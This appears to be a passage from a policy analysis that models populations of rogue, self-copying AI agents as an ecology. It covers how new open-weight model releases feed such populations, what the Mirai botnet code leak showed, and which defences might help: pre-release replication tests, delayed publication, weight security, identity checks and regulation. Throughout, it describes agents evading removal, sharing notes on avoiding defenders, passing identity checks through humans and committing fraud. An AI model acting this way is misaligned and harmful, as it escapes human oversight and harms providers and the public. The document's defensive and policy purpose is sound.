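If new weights enter the population when residents upgrade to them, the number of residents matters again. Suppose each resident has a 1% chance of switching to any given release, and each switch has a 20% chance of starting a lasting lineage. With 1,000 residents, the chance that a release starts at least one lasting lineage is about 86%, and the average wait for this to happen is 12 generations. With 100 residents, the chance is 18% and the wait is 55 generations. With ten residents, the chance is 2% and the wait is about 500 generations.

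Cutting the population from 1,000 to 100 thus makes the wait nearly five times as long, compared with ten times if there were no new models. The increase is smaller with new models because 1,000 agents already take advantage of most releases. Adding more agents would not help much, since no agent can upgrade to a model before it exists.

The benefit of keeping the population small also depends on how easily agents upgrade. If half the residents switched to each release, even a population of ten would have a 65% chance of success per release and would wait only about 15 generations for a success.

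This assumes that each upgrade succeeds or fails independently. But if a new model refuses to continue one agent's work, it will probably refuse the others' too. In the extreme case, upgrades to a given model either all succeed or all fail. Then, if one release in five is suitable and at least one agent always tries it, the wait is 50 generations regardless of population size.

### Replacement, coexistence and combination

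If the new model establishes itself and its agents need the same resources as the resident agents, the newcomers may replace the residents. Cadotte lists computing capacity, login credentials and places to run as resources that agents could compete for. Ecologists generally expect that two species cannot share exactly the same way of life indefinitely, and Hintze cites this rule when asking whether AI might compete with humans.

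If the available computers can hold only 1,000 agents, and agents on the new model leave 25% more successors than the rest, they would grow from one agent to half the population in about 31 generations. If the computers could hold only 100 agents, this would take about 21 generations. A small population may wait as long as a large one for a successful founder, but the founder's descendants then take over the small population sooner.

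They might also die out before taking over. Cadotte therefore weights each variant's rate of unauthorised copying by the probability that it eventually takes over. The same method works for damage. Suppose the old agents commit five frauds per generation, and the new ones would commit 50 but have only a 20% chance of taking over. The expected long-run figure is then 14 frauds per generation, whereas a forecast that ignored the chance of the new agents dying out would give 50. But if ten such models came out in turn, the probability that at least one would take over is 89%.

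Old and new agents can also coexist. Agents on small models might run on household devices while agents on large models rent data-centre cards, so the two groups would compete little. The old type can persist even as the new lineage grows if people keep starting founders with old weights.

The two groups might help each other. Crawley and Tanaka count as a member any AI system that takes part in the population's attempts to add members, whether it runs open weights, runs stolen weights, or is an existing agent that others recruited. But they assume the mix of agents stays constant as the population grows, so their formula does not cover a strong newcomer that joins a weaker group.

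There is some evidence of such help in bacteria. *Resistance variation and bacterial interactions shape adaptation of a genetically diverse pathogen population to antibiotic therapy* (2026) varied migration between populations made up of many strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. High migration kept more strains present and improved survival under antibiotics, most likely because of how the strains affected one another. The most successful strains already had high resistance and gained the most from having other bacteria around.

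The worst outcome for defenders is probably a new model combined with the residents' experience. Suppose an agent on the old model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to copy itself, and good notes on avoiding removal let it make eight attempts, so its R is 0.8. A founder with the new model succeeds 20% of the time but has no such notes, so defenders remove it after four attempts, and its R is also 0.8. An agent with the new model and the old notes makes eight attempts at 20%, so its R is 1.6.

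| | No notes (four attempts) | Notes (eight attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (10% success) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| New model (20% success) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A resident agent that upgrades to the new model immediately combines its own notes with the new model's capabilities, and a newly launched agent could get the same combination by finding a resident's notes on a public website. Defenders who had tested both kinds of agent before this happened would have concluded that neither could sustain itself. The example assumes that one model's notes are equally useful to another. In practice, some advice may be out of date or address only the old model's weaknesses.

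### When newcomers slow adaptation

Newcomers can also set a population back, because they may lack habits that the residents have acquired. Biologists call it gene swamping when immigrants' genes displace ones that are useful locally.

Suppose again that the number of agents is fixed by the available computers. Experienced agents leave 10% more successors than newcomers, and both groups pass on what they know. If new founders take 5% of the places in each generation, experienced agents settle at about 45% of the population. If founders take more than about 9%, experienced agents eventually disappear, because they lose places faster than they can regain them.

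This kind of dilution does not require sexual reproduction. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* describes a hospital where most new patients carry bacteria that antibiotics can kill. A resistant strain spreads while the hospital's treatments favour it. If the hospital changes its treatments so that resistance no longer helps, new patients' bacteria replace the resistant strain within weeks.

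Dilution requires limited room, however, such as the hospital's fixed number of beds. A heavily suppressed rogue population may use only a tiny share of the computers it could run on, in which case newcomers add to the residents without displacing them. A resident lineage with an R above one would then keep growing no matter how many inexperienced founders arrived.

Sexual recombination causes another kind of swamping. When a pesticide-resistant insect mates with a migrant, their offspring inherit a mixture of genes, so a set of genes that work well together can break up within a few generations. But agents that copy themselves pass on their notes whole. They can merge their notes with a newcomer's and go back to the old version if the result is worse, so mixing is much less risky for them than for insects.

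Immigration has also slowed adaptation in experiments. *Eco-evolutionary responses to plasmid-dependent phage constrain the spread of multidrug-resistance plasmids*, from May 2026, concerns a phage, a virus that in this case infects only bacteria carrying certain plasmids (small pieces of DNA that can pass between cells). The researchers tested 360 bacterial samples from populations exposed to the phage and found that resistance evolved more slowly in populations that received immigrants.

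Newcomers could also harm residents by drawing defenders' attention. If hundreds of careless founders appeared after a release, a cloud provider might tighten its identity checks, and experienced agents would lose accounts too. Biologists call this apparent competition, in which one group harms another by strengthening an enemy they share.

### Experiments on immigration and antibiotic resistance

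In 2007, Perron, Gonzalez and Buckling tested how immigration affects the evolution of antibiotic resistance by moving bacteria at different rates into environments that contained antibiotics. According to McGill University's summary, *How bacteria evolve into superbugs* (2007), high immigration brought in enough genetic variation for resistance to evolve. Gonzalez stressed that the rate of immigration was a key factor, not just whether it occurred.

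Resistance usually makes bacteria less competitive where there is no antibiotic, but the experiment also showed that this disadvantage disappeared as immigration increased. A larger supply of variants may make a population more likely to evolve resistance with little disadvantage. Frequent model releases could likewise help rogue agents find a model that evades defenders without costing more to run.

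Zhang and Buckling (2012), in *Phages limit the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance in experimental microcosms*, grew 24 small cultures of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* under each of several treatments, starting each culture with about a million cells. Every two days, for 12 rounds, they moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium. The repeated dilution wiped out populations that did not become resistant. In some treatments, they also added 1% of a separate culture each round as immigrants.

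Under the antibiotic kanamycin alone, 12 of the 24 populations survived. With immigrants from untreated cultures, 22 survived. About one cell in ten million became resistant per generation, and each untreated culture could hold more than 100 million cells, so the immigrants probably included some that were already resistant.

Zhang and Buckling then combined the antibiotic with a phage. Only one of 24 populations survived, and immigrants from untreated cultures did not help. Few, if any, of those immigrants would have had both kinds of resistance. But immigrants from cultures exposed to the phage greatly increased survival. Some of them were probably already resistant to the phage and needed only one more mutation to resist the antibiotic.

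The researchers also looked for apparent competition, in which immigrants would harm the residents by bringing in deadlier phages. The phages that arrived with immigrants from the phage-treated cultures were no more infective than those already there.

The same logic may apply to new AI models. Developers train them to write programs and use computers, so a founder is likely to arrive with those skills. Developers have much less reason to train a model to keep an account open under a false name. A defence that tests skills like this might hold up against a new release, as the phage did against untreated immigrants. It would hold up less well if the model had already been exposed to the defence, for instance through training data that included rogue agents' published notes.

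Combining defences also helps if a population has to get round them on its own. If escaping each of two defences requires a different change, and each change occurs in one copy in 100,000, only one copy in ten billion would have both by chance. A population of 1,000 would take 50 million generations to escape both, instead of 500 to escape one. But if some providers used only one of the defences, agents could get round them one at a time, because a lineage with a single useful change could multiply at those providers until the second appeared.

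Zhang and Buckling repeated the experiment with a strain that mutates about 100 times as fast. All its populations survived every treatment, so immigrants made no difference to survival, though most survivors grew much less well than their ancestors. Agents that can work out why they failed and rewrite their notes may resemble this strain. If so, immigration would matter mainly for abilities that depend on the weights.

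Experiments on insects gave results similar to those on bacteria exposed to one antibiotic. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* cites an experiment in which flour beetles survived an insecticide better after high migration from another population than after low migration. All of these experiments involved living things, and most used populations far larger than the number of rogue agents defenders would hope to leave.

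### What happened after Mirai's code became public

No population of rogue agents is known to have received new weights. The closest precedent is malware whose source code became public, which let anyone start a new botnet or improve an old one. Securelist's *Is Mirai Really as Black as It's Being Painted?* reports that the release of the code for Zeus, a program that steals banking details, led to a huge number of modified versions. Years later, many were still active and among the most widespread financial malware.

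Researchers have measured the effects of such a release most closely for Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. The next day, KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a blog that Mirai had recently attacked, predicted that many new botnets would follow.

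Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the Mirai malware from August 2016 to February 2017 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. In the eight weeks before Mirai's source code was released, people uploaded 24 different Mirai programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. By the end of January, the researchers had collected 594 from the service. If those include the first 24, new programs appeared about ten times as fast after the release as before it. Including programs caught by decoy devices, the researchers collected 1,028.

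These counts exaggerate the number of real variants. Mirai's attacks had made it famous, so more people were looking for it, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) notes that botnet operators commonly compile the same code for several kinds of processor. It is more informative that the programs contained 48 different lists of usernames and passwords, and that their control servers fell into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure with one another. Each group may have had a different operator, though the researchers could not prove this.

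Before the release, Mirai's author took less than two months to add more passwords, ways for the malware to hide itself on a device, and the ability to shut out rival malware. After the release, outsiders added features that the author's versions lacked, such as an attack on the system that internet providers use to manage home routers.

The researchers estimated each botnet's relative size by counting how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up that botnet's control servers.

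| Botnet | Most lookups in a day | Changes to its code |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mirai | 58,335 | several, before the release |
| Cluster 6 | 61,440 | no trend found |
| Cluster 2 | 36,378 | new targets and a new way to find its servers |
| Cluster 23 | 19th of 33 overall | frequent new passwords |

By mid-October, about two weeks after the release, clusters 2 and 6 had overtaken the original botnet. Cluster 6, the largest, showed no sign of further code changes, while the fast-changing cluster 23 remained small. Good code from outside therefore seems to have mattered more than later improvements, at least for these botnets. The size ranking is uncertain because Mirai infected mostly devices in South America and Asia, and the lookups came from the United States.

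Although the botnets coexisted, Mirai stopped competing malware on the devices it infected, including other versions of itself. Operators also attacked each other's servers, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses that the researchers identified.

It is less clear how much the release increased the total number of infected devices. SecurityWeek reported that the telecoms company Level 3 saw the number more than double afterwards, and Bizety's *Mirai Source Code Release Leads to Double in Botnets* gives figures of 213,000 before and 493,000 after. Antonakakis and colleagues counted only devices searching for victims at the start of each hour, because a count of internet addresses over a longer period can include the same device several times. They put the population at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, with a peak of about 600,000 at the end of November, just after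 variants began to use the router attack.

Mirai differs from a new AI model in two ways. People wrote its variants, so the counts reflect the work of dozens of criminals, not adaptation by the malware itself. The released code was also a complete, working botnet that could already spread, whereas new weights supply only ability. Publishing a rogue agent's harness and notes would be more like the Mirai release.

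The many new variants also did not stop the population from shrinking. Deutsche Telekom quickly fixed its customers' routers, and by late February only about 100,000 infected devices remained. Telefónica Colombia, the network with the most infections in September, had lost 98.5% of them, which Antonakakis and colleagues think may be due to action by its operator.

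## Ways to reduce the inflow, and what they cost

Defenders against rogue AI can try to keep dangerous weights from spreading, which lowers the number of founders, F, or their ability. They can also make it harder for an agent to get computers and money once it has the weights, which lowers the replication number, R. This second approach is still possible after weights are published, just as Deutsche Telekom could repair the routers that one Mirai variant was infecting even though it could not recall Mirai's published code. A few measures mainly shorten L, the time defenders need to catch up with a new model.

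### Testing a model before publishing it

A developer could run a replication test like Palisade's before publishing a model's weights, and keep the weights private if the model did too well. This would lower the R of future founders, because the models best at copying themselves would not be released.

The number of test runs a developer needs depends on how often agents will try to copy themselves in the outside world. If each agent makes five attempts, R stays below one as long as fewer than 20% succeed, and 14 runs without a success would establish that with 95% confidence. But an agent that goes unnoticed for ten days might make 240 attempts, and then a success rate of 0.42% is enough to bring R to one. To rule that out with the same confidence, the developer would need about 718 runs without a success. For a model that needs 18 data-centre cards, at an hour per run and $3 per card per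 hour, those runs would cost less than $40,000.

The tests are cheap, but their results can be wrong, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. The Toronto researchers got a small model to spread by writing a better harness for it, and in Crawley and Tanaka's example, a test of 16 agents would not reveal that 500 could sustain a population. A careful developer would remove the model's refusals, give it a strong harness, test copies of it in groups, and still leave a margin for later improvements. But a wide margin would keep some harmless and useful models private, particularly if the test machines have weaker defences than real ones.

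The American government has started to test AI models, mainly closed ones. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a classified benchmark of hacking skills. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers of models above a threshold can then choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the resulting framework leaves out American open-weight models, although one that made a breakthrough might come under review later. The framework therefore omits models that anyone can download, while covering closed models, which can supply a rogue population only through a leak, an escape or continued access to their developer's servers.

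### A head start for defenders

Developers could also wait before publishing a finished model's weights. If all of them waited 30 days, new models would arrive a month later but just as often, so the release interval, S, would not change. The benefit depends on what defenders do during the wait.

In the earlier example, the delay L was 45 days, of which defenders spent 25 learning to find agents on the new model and 20 on legal and administrative work. If they have access to the model, they can learn to find its agents before the weights are public, but the legal and administrative work has to wait until there are agents to act against. The table assumes, as before, that the rogue population takes as long to double during the delay as it takes to halve afterwards.

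| Head start | L after publication | Break-even release interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 90 days |
| 12 days | 33 days | 66 days |
| 14 days | 31 days | 62 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 20 days | 40 days |

Moonshot waited 12 days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, and 11 days for Kimi K3 (16 to 27 July), according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The longer periods come from the American debate. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft of the executive order allowed the government 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. In this example, where a record-setting open model arrives every seven weeks, the rogue population would grow 17-fold between releases with no wait but shrink by about 46% with a 30-day wait. A 90-day wait would bring no further gain and would delay lawful users' access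 by another two months.

However, the order's 30 days of access are for the government and come before the developer gives access to other "trusted partners", so a cloud company could get much less time. The order is also meant to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, whereas the companies best placed to stop a rogue agent may be server hosts and payment services.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes two early-access programmes that already existed, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which gave selected organisations the companies' strongest hacking models. In July the White House began to influence which organisations were selected and launched a clearinghouse for companies and government to deal with software vulnerabilities. If the participants fix flaws that agents would have used,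 these programmes lower R as well as L. However, they deal with closed models, and help with open ones only because open models acquire similar skills some months later.

Early access is meant to help defenders prepare for leaks, but it can also cause them. An employee of a customer with early access leaked Mistral's "miqu" model. If 50 partners held a model's weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Developers can avoid most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting partners query the model there.

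### One developer's restraint

If Z.ai had kept its record-setting GLM-5.1 private in April 2026, rogue agents would have waited only 13 days longer for a model at least as good, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In general, withholding a model delays access to its abilities only until a similarly skilled company releases a model that has them. One company's decision to withhold would hardly reduce F, since most people who wanted to start a founder could use another model.

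A restriction on one company can leave the others unaffected. On the evening of 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there was a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it.

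Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order did not cause the release, but the order did not stop the release either. For nearly three weeks, it also left defenders without two of the best available models, neither of which had public weights.

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to keep releasing model weights. In Sharma's account, they give the weights away and earn money from related services, while customers come to depend on their technology. A company that follows this strategy would gain customers if its rivals stopped releasing theirs.

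OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their best models private, and open models take about four to six months to catch up. Any one of the three could remove most of that delay by releasing a single model's weights, so withholding weights is more effective when every leading developer does it.

### Deleting a model after publication

Hugging Face can delete a model from its website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. If 10,000 people have copies and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting theirs on request, ten copies will remain on average. The chance that none remains is about 0.005%. Anyone with a remaining copy can upload it somewhere else, which is why Meta's requests to take down LLaMA failed.

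Deleting a model from Hugging Face can force agents that download weights there, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in Palisade's tests, to find another source. Deletion within an hour of publication might also limit how many people get a copy. After a few weeks, a determined person could easily find one elsewhere, and agents already running the model would lose nothing. Deletion therefore lowers F a little for a short time and barely changes R.

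### Safeguards that survive publication

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that other people cannot remove from a model's weights. If a model kept refusing to steal passwords or forge documents no matter what anyone did to it, agents running it would have fewer ways to get money and computers, so their R would be lower. Current safeguards are far from this. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that they are "effectively meaningless" for open-weight models.

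Training a model to resist tampering has had mixed results. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates attacks on the safeguards during training so that later fine-tuning has less effect on them. Qi and colleagues soon found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to the fine-tuning could break such protections.

Leaving knowledge out of a model has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This didn't hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt, and an agent that can search the web could find that information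 itself.

Filtering training data works better against rare, specialised knowledge than against self-replication, which depends largely on ordinary skills such as installing software. Even for hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability after Moonshot filtered its training data.

A safeguard also has to withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove it, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else. If removal cost $50,000 and 100 people wanted the result, one of them could pay and the other 99 could download it free. Stronger safeguards would therefore probably delay the inflow without permanently reducing it. The delay could still help defenders who need a few weeks to prepare.

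### Protecting weights from theft

Better security at AI companies would make leaks rarer, along with the sudden jumps in ability they can bring, but it would not affect the steady inflow from open releases.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

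| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The May 2025 security standard of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was meant to stop criminal groups but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. This puts its aim at roughly SL3, although the company's stated goal does not show that an attacker would have failed.

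Anthropic introduced a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second. Even a company that took a week to notice, as OpenAI did in July, would have time to interrupt the slower theft. But if the thief first compressed the weights from 16 bits per parameter to four, the transfer would take only 2.9 days. Strict limits also slow the company's own researchers, who often need to move weights between data centres.

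Insiders are hard to guard against because they have legitimate access. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer found guilty in January of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies. A court partially overturned his conviction in August. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four related entities, and China objected. The case concerned trade secrets rather than model weights, but an employee who can copy one may be able to copy the other. If an employee stole weights, a conviction would come far too late to stop the copies from spreading.

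RAND's levels describe human attackers. After the events of July 2026, AI companies also have to consider their own agents, which already run on company machines near the weights. A speed limit would apply to those agents too, provided they could not change it.

### Identity checks by computing providers

Companies that rent out computers can act against an agent regardless of which model it runs. They could require proof of identity before renting out powerful GPUs, check who is paying, and investigate accounts whose owners cannot explain what their programs do. This would reduce F because founders need computers to run on, and R because their copies do too.

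That double effect makes identity checks unusually effective in the source–sink model. The earlier example had a population of 50 agents, with ten founders per generation (F) and an R of 0.8. If checks blocked half of all attempts to rent a computer, by founders and copies alike, F would fall to five and R to 0.4, and the population would settle at about eight, compared with 25 if only F were halved.

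Every model failed the simulated check in AISI's RepliBench tests, which is the best evidence that such checks can work, but those tests date from 2025 and newer models may do better. A person could also pass the check for an agent. One verified account could start many copies, so providers would need to limit each account or keep checking what it does. Agents that are turned away could move to careless providers, much as Lumma's operators moved towards Russian data centres. The checks would also miss agents on hijacked television boxes, which don't rent their hardware.

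In November the United States adopted a rule that requires more customer checks, although for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it aims to stop companies getting round chip export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries.

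The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before going ahead. These records could help investigators trace who rented a server that a rogue agent used.

However, most rogue agents would be far too small for the rule to affect them. Its threshold is about 750 H100 cards, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An agent running a trillion-parameter model at four bits needs about seven cards, so 107 such agents could rent from one data centre without reaching the threshold. Customers based outside the restricted countries would not count towards the threshold.

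A lower threshold would require many more lawful customers to prove their identity and wait for approval. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

### The dispute over open weights

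Ending open releases altogether would reduce F much more than testing or delaying them, but it would deprive everyone who uses open models lawfully of new ones. This became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies wanted more scrutiny of open models, which would benefit companies that sell closed ones. Critics such as Trump administration adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

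Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. It had 25 signatories at launch (Lichtenberg, 2026), and CBS News later counted more than 70. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) puts the number at 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open models let hospitals, factories and small companies choose a cheaper model for routine work, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reply that attackers already use advanced AI, and that defenders therefore need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also warn that a few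 closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect.

A single point of failure can help defenders against rogue agents, however, because it gives them one place to cut the agents off. The inspection argument is stronger, because outside researchers can study how an open model behaves and share ways to recognise agents that run it.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, that Anthropic had never supported a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and action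 against industrial-scale distillation. Those two measures could slow Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, and so lengthen both S and the lag behind closed models.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. Self-replication is a less extreme case, since defenders can close an account or fix a flaw within days of finding it. Amodei thought tests should settle whether open models add to the risk. He also mentioned work by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer.

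### Hugging Face's investigation

The July attack provided the best example for the letter's argument. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' records with closed models on other companies' servers. This required submitting real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any stolen passwords to another company.

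The attacking agents ran mainly on OpenAI's unreleased prototype, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack. The ban would also have taken away the tool that worked.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer refusals, though the investigators would still have to send it sensitive data. Hugging Face has an interest in the dispute because it distributes open models and signed the letter.

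### How the benefit to defenders changes the models

Faster analysis of an attack shortens L, but perhaps not by much. If it cut L from 45 days to 42, the break-even release interval would fall from 90 days to 84. Finding the agents and doing the legal work could take up most of the remaining 42 days.

Open models might help more by lowering R. Defenders could use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before rogue agents arrive. Suppose an open release doubles the inflow from 10 to 20 founders per generation, with R at 0.8. The steady population would rise from 50 to 100, but if defenders used the same model to lower R to 0.6, it would return to 50.

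Whether defenders can compensate in this way depends on where R starts. If R is 0.95, they need to lower it only to 0.9 to offset a doubled inflow. If R is 0.4, they cannot offset it at all, because the population starts at about 17 and 20 founders arriving per generation would keep it at 20 or more even if R fell to zero. The defensive argument for open weights is therefore strongest where a population is close to sustaining itself and weakest where defenders already have it under control.

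A new model might also raise R by making agents better at copying themselves, and defenders would have to undo that increase as well. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies from place to place. A large cloud company might use a new model to fix its systems within days, while the owner of an old television box may never install an update. The number of rogue agents could then fall in data centres and rise on household devices. Even where defenders are quick, attackers can exploit the interval between a fix and its installation, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in Epoch AI's test.

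### Law and policy in December 2026

In the United States, no federal law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. Trump's June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to evaluate a model for abilities that could support serious cyber threats or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

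A draft bill from Anthropic deals more directly with loss of control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk could come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Imminent risk would be hard to prove for a model whose agents might take months to multiply. A suspension would also have little effect once the weights were public.

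Export law offers little help with open weights. According to Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights, but that category excluded weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in the November regulation on remote access to chips.

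Other American measures discourage the use of Chinese models without limiting their supply. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and a bill introduced that month would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, reports that officials were considering making companies disclose their use of such models. These policies may protect government data and reduce dependence on China but would hardly change F, because anyone can still download the weights.

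The European Union's AI Act requires developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open-weight models above that threshold must comply too. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since stealing it would give a thief little advantage.

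China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. They cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company that offers none there could publish weights for users abroad without falling under them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) discusses loss of control and the risks of open models but is not binding. Amodei argues that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because they would endanger it too. A similar argument could apply to rogue agents, which could rent or hijack Chinese computers as easily as American ones.
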